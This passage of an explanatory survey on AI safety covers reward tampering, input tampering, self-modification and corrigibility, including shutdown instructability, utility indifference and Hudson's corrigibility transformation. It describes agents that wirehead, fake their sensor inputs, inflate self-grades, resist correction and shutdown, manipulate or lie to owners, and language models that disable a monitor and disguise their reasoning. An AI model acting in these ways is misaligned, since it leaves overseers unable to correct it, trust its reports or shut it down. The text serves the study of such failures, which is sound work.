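Researchers have studied programs that respond to each other's code in this way. The simplest program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which makes it fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

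A program called FairBot avoids this by cooperating if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although there seems to be an endless regress because each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) resolves the regress with Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make them both cooperate, so the theorem applies and the proof exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that nobody can exploit such programs, and that they don't need to be copies of one another.

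Designers could hide the reward function, but then people couldn't check it for mistakes. An inspector who reads robots' reward functions and locks up the robots with bad ones breaks the privacy assumption just as a rival does. Everitt and colleagues suggest judging case by case how far the assumptions hold.

### When the owner's reaction is informative

A TI-considering agent may also tamper with its reward function to learn something from the user's response. Suppose 10 grams of dust are equally likely to be in the study or the bedroom, and a robot has enough power to clean only one room. The user knows which room the dust is in. If the robot guesses, it expects 5 points.

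The robot could instead change its function to reward only dust from the study, but the time this takes would lose it 0.5 points. If the dust is in the bedroom, the owner notices the change and restores the function, and the robot then knows to clean the bedroom. If the owner does nothing, the robot cleans the study. Either way it collects the dust, so a TI-considering robot expects 9.5 points from tampering.

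A TI-ignoring robot plans as if it would never see its later reward functions, so it expects only 4.5 points from the same trick and doesn't change its reward function. For the same reason, it can't plan to learn from a real correction.

Designers can also give a TI-considering robot a way to get the information that loses fewer points. If it could ask the owner where the dust is and lose only 0.1 points, it would expect 9.9 points from asking and have no reason to tamper.

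### False inputs

Current-RF optimization doesn't prevent input tampering. The method's formula scores states of the world, but a real reward function often receives only sensor readings. If the robot shakes its dust sensor so that it registers 10 grams an hour instead of 5, today's function awards 80 points for the day instead of 40. Shaking the sensor doesn't change the function, so judging by today's function gives the robot no reason to leave the sensor alone.

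Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The agent sees only four tiles at a time and gets reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

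Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied an extreme case, the delusion box, which lets an agent choose its own observations. In the argument as Hibbard presents it, an agent can get 1 point per step with the box and an average of r points without it, where r is less than 1. If P is the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most

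rP + (1 − P)

If r is 0.8, the box is the better choice once P exceeds about 0.83. The agent can raise P by exploring, so it will eventually use the box.

An agent that shares its observations with its reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it uses them to choose its actions. It loses this reason if the reward function uses separate sensors.

Language models can learn a simple form of input tampering when they grade their own work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do arithmetic and summarize news articles. When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

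The reward rule in this experiment never changed. The model's reward was whatever grade it reported, so a current-RF agent with the same rule would also have a reason to inflate its grades.

Africa and Ting reduced the inflation by keeping the models' self-grades from affecting the reward. The models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades counted. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether developers deploy them.

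What counts as an input isn't always obvious. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an agent's reward depends on its internal state of need, which the agent can reset. The paper classifies the reset as input tampering, although the state is also part of the agent.

### Rewards based on beliefs

Hibbard responds to input tampering by proposing to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world. A robot that shakes its dust sensor knows it did so, and with a good model it wouldn't count the extra readings as dust.

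In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one of two positions. The agent gets 1 point whenever it correctly predicts the next position. It can watch the switch, or it can replace its view of the switch with a picture of its choice. If it watches, it is certain of the answer at three of every four steps and has an even chance at the fourth, so it averages

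(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

If the agent always replaces its view with a picture, it has to guess and scores 0.5 on average, so it keeps watching. An agent rewarded for matching the picture could score 1 at every step by choosing a picture that agreed with its prediction.

Hibbard proves this for only two examples. The method also requires designers to describe what they want before they know what the agent's model will look like. If they specify "dust", the model might contain nothing that matches the description, or several things that do. And if the environment is completely predictable, an agent with an accurate model has no reason to keep observing it.

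Everitt and colleagues generalize the method and identify another difficulty, which is that the model itself may change. Suppose a robot represents 90 percent confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and an update to its model reverses the order of the two numbers. A reward function that uses the first number as the probability of a clean floor will then reward dirty floors.

A TI-considering agent may resist improvements to its model. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model if the model is private and the reward function is fixed. Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-RF optimization can remove the reason for both kinds of tampering.

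This result depends on two further conditions. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent must also be able to observe whether it has done the task. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish dust from sand, its beliefs won't either.

Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, this function could give reward only while the agent follows that policy. But designers who could write down such a policy could program the agent to follow it directly.

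### How an indifferent agent damages itself

The 2016 analysis by Everitt and colleagues compares three agents that can modify themselves. Let u(now) be the utility function an agent has today and u(next) the one it will have after its next action. Each agent values an action by adding a score for the immediate result to the discounted value, V, of what follows:

Hedonistic: u(next) + γ × V(today's policy)

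Ignorant: u(now) + γ × V(today's policy)

Realistic: u(now) + γ × V(the next policy)

The hedonistic agent corresponds to the standard agent in the vacuum example, the ignorant agent to the TI-ignoring one, and the realistic agent to the TI-considering one. Their attitudes to self-modification follow from these formulas:

| | Self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving |
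| Ignorant | Is indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

In the worst case, a hedonistic agent that has given itself maximum utility devotes itself to staying on and could be hard to stop. It might instead stop caring whether it stays on. Everitt and colleagues leave open which outcome to expect.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to replacing its policy because it predicts its future actions from its current policy, even if its plan replaces that policy. It therefore assigns the same value to a plan that installs a terrible policy as to an otherwise identical plan that doesn't, and either can be optimal.

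Because of this indifference, even a tiny gain can lead the robot to damage its reward function by accident. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can save a minute by driving through a puddle that will short-circuit the memory holding its reward function. A minute of cleaning is worth about 0.08 points. The TI-ignoring robot counts this gain but ignores the damage to its reward function, so it drives through the puddle and may collect nothing for the rest of the day. If the water would ruin its motor instead, the robot would take the longer route, because it does predict physical damage that stops it from collecting dust.

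Designers can reduce this risk by storing the reward function in waterproof memory and keeping a backup outside the robot. They could also make the current reward function penalize puddles, but then they would have to know which accidents to expect.

The realistic agent would avoid the puddle, but it can protect its current utility function too strongly. If it learns its values by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in, it has a reason to make itself stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected utility, even though doing so might reveal that its picture of the world is wrong.

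### Drift through small mistakes

The proof that a realistic agent modifies itself safely assumes that it always chooses the best action. Tětek and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent's first choice, including any self-modification, fall short of the best by at most ε in expected value. They show that the loss can then grow exponentially over time.

The cause is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so the agent can stay within its initial error of ε even if

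δ = ε/γ^(t−1)

The loss can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most utility available. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the worst case develops as follows:

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.0 |
| 67 | 10, which is everything |

An agent that can't modify itself and stays within ε of the best at every step never loses more than 0.01 in this sense. If γ is 0.99, the limit takes about 230 steps to grow tenfold instead of 22, so designers can slow the growth by making the agent care more about the future.

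The same derivation suggests that an agent counting every step of a finite run equally could never lose more than ε. But staying within ε of the best result over a whole long run is much harder.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that real agents will do this badly. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent. Regular correction would be the obvious remedy, but a realistic agent has a reason to resist it. After drifting, the agent would protect whatever function it then had.

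Experiments with current systems show changes in stated values but don't establish how common harmful drift is. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents worked under different written value statements, which some of them could revise between rounds. The revised statements became longer and more specific to the task. The range of average final scores was three times as wide with fixed values as with revisable ones. These statements are instructions to a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would change a reward function.

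According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), self-modifications that improve an agent's performance now may weaken its ability to learn later, until human feedback becomes "toothless". The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that existing studies don't establish how often agents drift without an attacker, and recommends testing for such drift separately from attacks.

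### A learned evaluator

Current-RF optimization requires a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. Many learning agents observe only the reward for what they have just done, so they have to learn an approximation of that function. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) use such an approximation to decide which experiences an agent should learn from.

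Their method, MCVL, adds a check to a standard learning algorithm. The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates the long-term reward that follows. Together these form its evaluator. When the agent has a new experience, it does the following:

1. It copies itself and trains one copy with the new experience and another without it, for the same number of steps.
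2. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores both with its present evaluator, which stays fixed during the comparison.
3. It keeps the experience if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other, and otherwise discards it.

To save time, the agent normally runs the check only when the observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction.

The training in step 1 has to be long enough to change behavior. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single training step, the check didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behavior changed, its evaluator had already learned to rate the new behavior favorably.

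If the evaluator's estimate of a policy's true value is never wrong by more than ε, MCVL provably rejects any experience that would make the agent more than 2ε worse, and never rejects one that would make it more than 2ε better. For example, suppose ε is 2 points and learning from an experience would lower the agent's true return from 40 to 35. The evaluator scores the new policy at most 37 and the current one at least 38, so the agent discards the experience.

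The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses might still add up as the evaluator keeps learning from the experiences it accepts. The proof also doesn't establish that ε will be small, and Opryshko and colleagues say this isn't guaranteed in general.

The tests of MCVL covered four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with 10 runs for each. In one gridworld, a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the true reward is still higher for diamonds. In another, a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. One of the robot tasks has a hidden button that gives 50 points if a robot arm stays near it for 15 steps.

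The standard algorithms learned to exploit these faults. MCVL did not, and it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. In the tomato task, however, it needed a model that tracked the true state of the plants, and Opryshko and colleagues supplied one. The result supports the idea behind belief-based rewards, but doesn't show that MCVL can recognize false inputs on its own.

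A simpler method worked nearly as often. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent learn from every experience without any check. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It did much worse in a gridworld where a shortcut carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present, because the frozen model contained errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the model until its predicted reward far exceeded any reward it could achieve.

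Much of the protection therefore seems to come from learning the reward from clean data, and the check matters most where that data leaves gaps. MCVL needs starting data without hacking, and when it lacked such data in one gridworld, it did no better than the standard algorithm. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected the data in safe versions with the fault removed, so they had to know what the fault was. In the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the fault.

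If the starting data trains the evaluator to rate the wrong thing highly, MCVL may entrench the mistake. MCVL's checks also made training in the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The slowest case took 272 minutes instead of 65.

These experiments test whether an agent can protect good values from bad updates, not whether it would accept a human correction. In the MCVL version of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with the right preferences and the switch could corrupt them. In Everitt and colleagues' original version, the agent starts with the wrong preferences and the user tries to correct them.

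MCVL resembles a TI-considering agent because it predicts how an update would change its later behavior and judges the result by its current values. If its evaluator had learned to value rocks and a user then began to reward diamonds, the copy trained on the user's reward would gather diamonds. The evaluator would score that copy lower, and the agent would probably discard the correction as if it were a hack. Designers could exempt the user's corrections from the check, but the agent would then need a reliable way to distinguish corrections from tampering.

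## How close each method comes to corrigibility

An agent can have no reason to resist correction and still not be corrigible. Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2015, set out five criteria for an agent with a shutdown button and a normal goal, U_N:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
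4. It has an incentive to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

Soares and colleagues also list informal requirements. A corrigible agent shouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about the damage. It must tolerate their attempts to change it or switch it off, and preferably help with them.

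### Scores on the criteria

Suppose that pressing the button replaces a cleaning robot's normal function with one that rewards shutting down. The compensated robot receives an exact payment, calculated from the situation it has reached. The three kinds of agent then compare as follows:

| | TI-considering | TI-ignoring | Compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when told | Yes, once the new function is in place | Yes, once the new function is in place | Yes, because the payment is already settled |
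| Doesn't prevent the order | No, being off scores less by today's function | Yes for a change of function, no for a power cut | Yes for any event that the payment covers |
| Doesn't cause the order | Only if working scores higher than being off | Yes, it expects no gain from a new function | Yes, the payment cancels any gain |
| Builds stoppable helpers | No, helpers that nobody can stop clean more | No, adding a stop command takes time from cleaning | No, the payment makes up for any harm after a press |
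| Otherwise pursues the normal goal | Yes, but this includes resisting correction | Yes, it plans as if no order will come | Yes, the chance of an order doesn't affect its choices |
| Is honest | No, a lie may prevent a correction | Partly, it may still lie to get more cleaning done | Partly, it may still lie to get more cleaning done |
| Repairs safety measures | No, it is better off with a broken button | No, repairs take time from cleaning | No, it expects the same score with a broken button |

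Soares and colleagues proved that their own compensated agent meets the first criterion and fails the fourth. It does worse than the table shows on the second and third, because its compensation term gives it a reason to manage the news. It meets the fifth only in a way they consider undesirable, since it pursues U_N as if nobody could press the button. The TI-ignoring agent's scores on the second and third criteria rest on the claim by Everitt and colleagues that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence a private, state-based reward function. The last two rows are inferences from what each agent maximizes.

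The TI-ignoring and compensated agents fail the fourth criterion because they follow the fifth so strictly, a tension that Soares and colleagues leave unresolved.

"Partly" may be a generous score for honesty. A robot could falsely tell its owner that the hall floor is still wet so that it can clean without interruption. The owner then can't see what the robot is doing in the hall and may miss a reason to correct it, even though the robot didn't lie to avoid correction.

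### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define a version of corrigibility for a single decision about shutdown. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The agent and all its helpers shut down whenever the person requests it.
- **Vigilance.** The agent makes sure that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be better off on average if it shut down than if it continued.
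- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down doesn't harm the person on average.

In symbols, H = 0 means that the person requests shutdown, S = 0 means that the agent has shut down, and U is the person's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Obedience and caution are then

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0

The "do" means that the agent would obey even a request that the person would never make in practice.

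Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent never leaves the person worse off, on average, than the neutral level of 0. Whenever shutting down would be better, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutting it down. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is no worse than 0 on average.

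Suppose that each day a cleaning robot is equally likely to raise its owner's utility by 10 points or lower it by 30, and that switching it off in the morning leaves utility unchanged. An owner who can tell which kind of day it is will switch the robot off on bad days and average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. If the robot persuades the owner that every day is good, the owner will leave it on and average 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 points, even though the robot would have obeyed any order to stop.

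Caution prevents an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Without caution, a cleaning robot might hold up a heavy wardrobe while cleaning behind it. If the wardrobe would fall as soon as the robot lost power, even a vigilant owner would have to let the robot continue.

### What indifference leaves out

Utility indifference directly addresses only one of the three conditions, obedience. Carey and Everitt prove that it can produce weak shutdown instructability, in which the agent obeys every request that has some chance of occurring under its policy. Their proof assumes that the person stays vigilant, that the agent stays able to obey, that both possible instructions have a nonzero probability whatever the agent does, and that shutting down is never harmful on average. The proof therefore assumes vigilance and caution and doesn't derive them from the compensation.

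Most importantly, neither method gives the AI a reason to keep the person informed. The AI that manipulates its operator for a small bonus is obedient but doesn't ensure vigilance, whether it is compensated or TI-ignoring. A TI-ignoring agent also has no reason to be cautious unless its current reward function happens to penalize whatever would make shutdown dangerous.

A badly informed person can still be vigilant, for example by always requesting shutdown, but then the agent is useless. With more information about what the agent will do, the person can safely let it run more often.

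Shutdown instructability meets some of the informal requirements that Soares and colleagues set out for corrigibility. The agent has to make sure that a shutdown request shuts down both it and its helpers. It can't use threats or deception to avoid a shutdown that the person needs. But it may manipulate the person in other ways if it does enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

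The definition also concerns behavior, whereas the five criteria concern incentives. This makes it easier to test, because the tester doesn't need to know why the agent acts as it does. But a test result applies only to a particular agent and person. A robot might be shutdown instructable with an attentive owner but not with one who ignores its reports.

An agent might also shut down at the right times without following instructions. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what the user really wants. But if the user came to care only about whether the chatbot followed their instructions, the same behavior would give them −1 point, compared with 0 if it shut down.

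Obedience and vigilance protect people who change their minds in this way. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has both properties if and only if letting it run is at least as good on average as shutting it down, under any change in the person's wishes and requests that doesn't make the person less vigilant.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes a reward but treats obedience, vigilance and caution as strict constraints. Checking vigilance and caution requires the person's true utility function, and designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximize it. Approximations may be more practical. An agent could learn to explain the consequences of its plans, other AIs could debate the plans, and researchers could look inside the agent for signs of lying. Carey and Everitt also suggest using indifference methods to remove the agent's reason to lie.

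### How indifference relates to corrigibility

This last suggestion treats indifference as one component of a corrigible agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke took a similar view in 2017. In their conclusion, they hope research will move beyond indifference to corrigibility, a more general property where an agent actively helps people guide it toward better rewards.

Under other definitions, indifference is almost a substitute for corrigibility. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every update sent through the designated channels would not change the agent's best actions. When an update changes only the reward function, a TI-ignoring agent and an exactly compensated agent both seem to pass this test. But neither has a reason to repair the channel if it breaks.

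Soares and colleagues have a more ambitious aim. Ideally, they want a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, though they say researchers aren't close to formalizing this. Such a system would have a reason to seek out corrections, which an indifferent agent lacks even if it is confident that its goal is wrong.

Helping with correction can even conflict with indifference. Suppose a robot's owner is about to install a mopping function, and the robot could give up 0.4 points of cleaning to report that the study floor is bare wood. The report would probably change the owner's decision, so a helpful robot would make it. An indifferent robot wouldn't, because it won't give up any reward to influence a correction, whether by lying or by telling the truth.

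A simple mathematical test can't separate these cases either. Soares and colleagues model one kind of manipulation as an action that lowers the agent's score under U_N and makes a button press less likely. But an agent that puts extra effort into making a helper stoppable may also lower its score and, by reassuring its programmers, make a press less likely.

Indifference therefore seems best suited to the minimum requirement, that an agent tolerate correction. Designers could use the current function to reward accurate reports, just as they could reward preparation, but if they misspecify what the owner needs to know, the agent could leave the owner misinformed.

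### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method, first released in 2025 and revised in August 2026, combines ideas from both designs. In symbols, the transformed agent's immediate reward for taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if it accepts updates

Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses them

Q is the long-term reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action, refused updates and kept serving that goal. δ (delta) is a small bonus.

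Maximizing only an immediate reward wouldn't be enough to make an agent corrigible. If updates could still replace its goal, the agent would block them because it would predict a higher long-term reward from doing so. Letting the agent refuse updates freely removes this motive, and calculating its reward as if it had refused, even when it accepts, removes the reason to refuse.

The transformed agent ranks its actions as if its current goal would stay in force, as a TI-ignoring agent does. It also gets the same reward for accepting a change as it would have gotten without the change, as a compensated agent does, but its reward doesn't depend on what the new goal will be worth.

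The ability to refuse also helps with training, where a TI-ignoring agent can't observe what would have happened without a correction. Hudson suggests making some updates fail during training even when the agent accepts them. The agent can then learn from experience what happens after a refusal, although people have to tolerate some failed updates.

Hudson's main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until the first update request. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal would perform better, as measured by the original goal, if the agent kept its goal through every update.

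The transformed agent also lets people interrupt an action partway through. It receives its reward after choosing the action and before carrying it out, so an interruption can't reduce the reward. If the reward depended on the result, the agent might prefer actions that people were less likely to interrupt. Hudson proves that, when the agent has a wide enough choice of actions, the only goals that avoid this problem are those that extend one step ahead and don't depend on an action's results.

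Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to reach a target by crossing tiles that could send shutdown signals. One kind of tile was a designated channel and the other was not, and each kind had a button that disabled it. Hudson wanted the agent to disable only the undesignated channel.

The transformed agent usually did this. A standard learning agent almost never did. Neither did agents that received a small or large reward for accepting updates, nor an agent that couldn't refuse updates sent through the designated channel.

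In the second gridworld, the agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit from then on. The transformed agent came closest to behaving as if no updates existed while still accepting them. An agent with a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well overall, but it often ignored ripe fruit next to it and went looking for supervised fruit to get updated, which is the kind of behavior the third criterion rules out.

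In Hudson's experiment with language models, describing the transformed goal cut how often the models disabled the monitor from 73 percent to 1 percent. The monitor was also a language model, and it caught nearly all the models' plans to cheat, so their attempts to disguise their reasoning achieved little. Hudson expects models to learn the transformed goal more robustly through training than from a prompt, and suggests testing this.

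According to Hudson, the transformation meets the first three criteria and the fifth, and the extended version for helpers addresses the fourth. Hudson leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal. Like an indifferent agent, the transformed agent therefore tells its owner about the wooden floor only if the original goal rewards this.

It also doesn't prepare for corrections. Like the indifferent robots, it would use up its water before a mopping update, because its reward is calculated as if it refuses the update. Hudson warns that an agent may do serious damage before anyone requests an update, and may also block a shutdown as an unintended side effect of its work.

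### Separate objectives in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a different approach, based on its proof that no single reward function can meet all five criteria in every environment of a certain class. These environments let the agent rewrite later rewards, and they contain states that people consider catastrophic but the reward function scores above zero. Shutting down scores zero, so an agent that maximizes its total reward would stay in a catastrophic state rather than shut down.

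Evaluating plans with the current reward function removes an agent's incentive to rewrite its rewards. However, if that function is mistaken, it can still rank a catastrophe above shutting down until someone changes the function.

The paper replaces the single reward with five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's decision before acting.
2. Keep the off switch as likely to work as it was before.
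3. Say only things that are true.
4. Avoid actions with a large or irreversible impact.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these objectives, with weights α₁ to α₅. In the single-step version, it scores +1 on the first objective if it waits, and −1 if it acts immediately or switches itself off. Failing to wait therefore loses it 2α₁. The most it could gain in return is 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from low impact and 2Bα₅ from the task, where B is the largest possible task score. Waiting is always better if

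α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

With this and similar conditions on the other weights, the paper proves that the agent meets every criterion except the one about helpers, which doesn't arise in a single step. Another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. If such an agent learns each objective with a small error and plans almost optimally, its probability of violating a safety requirement stays below a limit that depends on those errors.

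This approach gives safety a definite value compared with the task, which indifference doesn't do. A cleaning robot designed this way would give up a whole day's cleaning to keep its off switch working. But in the single-step version, the second objective penalizes any change in the chance that the switch works, so taken literally it also discourages the robot from repairing a broken switch.

The design discourages lies, but an assistant that says nothing also gets the full score for truthfulness, so people may not learn what they need to know. The paper's proof that people benefit on average assumes that they are already vigilant and that shutdown is harmless on average.

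These assumptions are necessary because, as the paper also proves, neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. A corrigible agent can do harm if people let it continue when they shouldn't, and an agent that ignores orders can happen to do good. The paper adds that if attackers can alter the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever break the safety requirements, although people can check its behavior over a limited number of steps.

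### Other ways to pose the shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for less than full corrigibility. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves that, under some plausible conditions, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will act on that preference, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. Lacking a preference in this way differs from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between 40 points with an early shutdown and 40 points with a late one will prefer the late shutdown if it comes with 41 points instead. Thornley's agent still has no preference, so nobody has to calculate the exact compensation. Like Thorstad, Hudson objects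 that the proposal can reduce performance, and adds that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain to survive.

Thorstad argued in 2026 that researchers should pose the problem differently when they use it to support claims about existential risk. Thorstad considers only situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, allows the agent to encourage people to shut it down, and adds the person's request to the model. A dog may prefer to eat something on the ground but drop it when its owner tells it to. An agent may likewise learn from a shutdown request that continuing is dangerous, or give the request weight because it cares about what people want. This weakens the general argument that AI systems will resist shutdown, but it makes less difference to TI-ignoring and compensated agents. They plan by their present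 reward function until it changes, so they respond to a request in this way only if that function already gives weight to what people want.
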